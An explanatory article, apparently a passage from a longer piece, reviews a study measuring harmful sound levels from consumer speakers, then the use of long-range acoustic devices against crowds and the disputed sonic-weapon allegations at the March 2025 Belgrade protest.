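| Parametric speaker | 85.1 | 84.2 | 97.1 | 28.6 |
| Loudspeaker | 59.4 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 64.2 |
| Vehicle loudspeaker system | 75.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 | 33.7 |
| Vibration speaker | 47.7 | 36.1 | 27.3 | 18.4 |
| Laptop | 63.0 | 64.5 | 45.5 | 3.0 |
| Three laptops | 65.6 | 63.8 | 57.5 | 4.7 |
| Phone | 59.4 | 58.3 | 16.9 | 6.5 |
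| Three phones | 59.8 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 12.5 |

Four set-ups exceeded a guideline. The smart speaker and the headphones did so at both low and high frequencies, the loudspeaker only at low ones, and the parametric speaker only at high ones. A parametric speaker uses ultrasound to send audible sound in a narrow beam. This one also emitted its 40 kHz carrier wave at 117.7 dB, above the average limit of 114.1 dB, so it might pose a risk even in normal use.

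The high-frequency results exceeded the average limits by less than 4 dB, which is less than the variation among the limits themselves. At 20 kHz, the limits have an average of 96.9 dB but a median of 105 dB, and the parametric speaker exceeded only the average. Laptops and phones stayed at least about 20 dB below the limits. Adding more of them raised the level only slightly, since three equally loud devices together are only about 5 dB louder than one.

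The low-frequency comparison is harder to interpret because Wixey and colleagues compared A-weighted measurements with a curve that seems to use unweighted ones, which makes the devices look quieter than they were. Without A-weighting, the vibration speaker would also exceed the curve at 60 Hz, where it produced about 50 dB and the limit is 42 dB. But the curve is a guide to disturbance, not injury. The loudest low tone, at 71.6 dBA, was well below the level at which the NIOSH rule begins to limit exposure during a working day.

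The clearest damage was to the smart speaker. About five minutes into the 17 kHz tone, its output dropped sharply and never recovered. It smelled of burning and could no longer reproduce sound above about 5 kHz, which explains its low readings at 19 and 21 kHz. The manufacturer promised an update, but Wixey and colleagues had been unable to confirm it by the time they published. Because the speaker failed so quickly, it would also be a poor tool for exposing someone to sound for weeks.

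The sound would also be hard to hide. While playing the 17 kHz tone, the smart speaker also produced sound near 6,300 Hz at 75 dB, which most people would hear. The headphones produced much less unintended sound, and because they sit close to the ear, they are the most worrying device in the test.

Wixey and colleagues did not expose anyone to the tones, for ethical reasons. They measured what devices can emit, so their description of the attacks as "potentially very harmful" depends on the uncertain health evidence. They acknowledge that they did not establish whether victims would notice the sound or be susceptible to it.

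The countermeasures Wixey and colleagues propose include limiting loudspeakers to audible frequencies, filtering other frequencies out of audio files, showing users when a speaker is active, and requiring apps to ask permission before using it. Security software could flag programs that change the volume for no obvious reason, and owners can keep their speakers unreachable from the internet. They also adapted a program that warns of sound at chosen frequencies, though an ordinary computer microphone may miss the highest and lowest frequencies.

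This study used ordinary software to play plain sine waves, with no machine learning. An adversarial perturbation can be faint because it exploits the way a network processes sound, and ultrasonic commands exploit distortion in a microphone. A sound that damages hearing, however, has to deliver enough energy to the ear, so no choice of waveform would make a phone that reaches 60 dB at one metre deafen someone across a room. Software could more plausibly learn to make sounds more unpleasant at a given level, since unpleasantness depends on perception and people can rate it, but that would not make them more damaging to the ear.

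### Devices built for use against people

A long-range acoustic device (LRAD) is a powerful loudspeaker that sends speech or a warning tone in a narrow beam. The German broadcaster DW reports that freighter crews off Somalia have used LRADs against pirates and that US police used one to disperse protesters at the 2009 G20 summit in Pittsburgh. Greek police used acoustic devices against migrants at the Turkish border in 2021.

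Earshot's *Sonic attack on a silent vigil* reports that one model, the LRAD 450XL, can reach 145 dB. If that figure applies at one metre, as is usual for loudspeakers, and the level falls by 6 dB with each doubling of distance, a person in the beam would receive about 105 dB at 100 metres, 117 dB at 25 metres and 125 dB at 10 metres. For sound at the frequencies people hear best, the NIOSH rule would allow just under five minutes of exposure a day at 100 metres, 18 seconds at 25 metres and 3 seconds at 10 metres. The rule concerns repeated exposure over a career, so a person who exceeds it once will not necessarily lose hearing. Within about two metres, however, the sound would exceed the 140 dB ceiling for even a brief exposure.

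High-frequency deterrents work by annoying people, at much lower sound levels. They play tones near the upper limit of hearing, which young people are more likely to hear than older adults, so an adult who sets one up may not be able to hear how loud it is. The evidence on their health effects has the same gaps as the evidence on high-frequency sound in general.

Wixey and colleagues cite an argument that hearing loss makes a poor weapon because the victim does not feel it at once. Someone who wants to clear a street needs an immediate effect, such as pain, annoyance or fear. Sound can cause fear without much energy, so it is hard to work out afterwards whether a device caused a panic.

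### The Belgrade protest of March 2025

On 15 March 2025, a huge crowd in Belgrade was keeping 15 minutes of silence for people killed when a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad. The crowd on Kralja Milana, a main boulevard, suddenly split down the middle and ran to the sides. Reuters' *Mystery sound at Serbia protest sparks sonic weapon allegations* (2025) quotes a protester who described a sound "like some powerful machine hurtling up from behind". Some people went to hospital with nausea, headaches and dizziness. DW reported that Aleksandar Vučić, then Serbia's president, called the claim that police had used a sonic weapon "a vile lie". He argued that such a weapon makes a piercing sound and that nobody had heard one.

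Serbian authorities acknowledged that the police owned LRADs. European Western Balkans' *Despite denials Serbian govt proven to have deployed sonic devices* (2025) reports that some were at the protest, though their presence does not show that anyone switched them on.

Earshot, a nonprofit that investigates sound, makes the most detailed case that someone used an acoustic device. It worked with CRTA, a Serbian civil society group that had collected 3,244 written statements, and interviewed 15 witnesses. In the statements, 72% of people described a physical sensation and 59% described a sound like a machine or vehicle. The interviewed witnesses ruled out fireworks and running footsteps, and seven of the eight who listened to a sample of a jet engine said it was similar to what they had heard. Earshot concludes that the source was "highly likely" an LRAD 450XL.

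These accounts are good evidence that many people had a frightening experience, but weaker evidence of what caused it. People chose whether to submit a statement, and many did so while the media were already discussing a sonic weapon. Earshot also found no verifiable trace of the sound in recordings, which it attributes to the narrowness of an LRAD's beam. In its simulation, the sound level 160 metres away is 103 dB in the centre of the beam, 75 dB at 12 degrees to the side and 60 dB at 18 degrees.

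The beam's width makes this explanation doubtful. At 160 metres, 18 degrees off the axis is 52 metres to the side, so a beam aimed down the middle of an ordinary street would fill it. Earshot estimates the background noise at about 50 dB. Phones among the people who felt the sound should therefore have recorded something at least 25 dB louder. Noise reduction in phones can distort recordings, but it is unlikely to have removed such a loud sound from nearly all of them.

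Belgrade's Higher Public Prosecutor's Office reached the opposite conclusion in September 2026, in a statement reprinted in Mondo's *Više javno tužilaštvo*. The office attributed the panic to protest stewards who, following their own withdrawal plan, took off their vests and ran to the sides. People nearby saw them and fled, and the movement spread along the street for 32 seconds. The prosecutors considered the recordings with an unusual roar to be altered because other recordings of the same moment, including 58 from civil society groups, lacked it.

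The timing fits a chain reaction. Sound travels about 11 kilometres in 32 seconds, so the panic moved far more slowly than a single blast of sound would have. But a loud noise could have started the chain reaction, and an operator could have moved the beam.

Other parts of the prosecutors' case are weak. They argue that a real weapon would have affected everyone there, not just the 151 people who gave statements. But those 151 were the people who answered a summons, and a directional device would not affect everyone equally. The prosecutors also say that the LRAD's manufacturer, Genasys, confirmed that nobody had used one. Genasys said only that the evidence it had seen so far did "not support" such use. The company also cited an early analysis by CRTA and Earshot, and Earshot has since abandoned its initial theory that the sound came from a vortex cannon, a device that fires rings of air.

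Serbia's security agency commissioned an investigation from Russia's Federal Security Service, which found that nobody had used such devices. 444's *Politico* (2026), a Hungarian summary of Politico's reporting, describes tests in which the two agencies aimed two LRAD models at dogs from 25 to 200 metres away and recorded no change in behaviour. At full power, the larger model should produce about 117 dB at 25 metres, which ought to disturb a dog. Without knowing the levels used in the tests, we can infer little about what a crowd would have felt.

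In November 2026, a commission of Serbia's Supreme Public Prosecutor's Office severely criticised the Belgrade prosecutors. *Šta je Komisija otkrila o "zvučnom topu"* (2026) reports that the commission found they had decided in advance that nobody had used a sonic weapon, and had asked the security agency to check 154 people who had given statements about one. The prosecutors rejected this in Kurir's *VJT U BEOGRADU ODGOVORILO NA KRITIKE VRHOVNOG TUŽILAŠTVA*, saying that the commission identified no evidence of a weapon and that witnesses disagreed widely, with some reporting an aircraft or a tank and others only heat, fear or no sound.

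The commission's findings make the official investigation hard to trust, but they do not show that police used a device. The recordings remain the strongest evidence against a powerful LRAD beam, because Earshot, as well as the prosecutors, could not find the sound in them. It is still unknown what first frightened the crowd.
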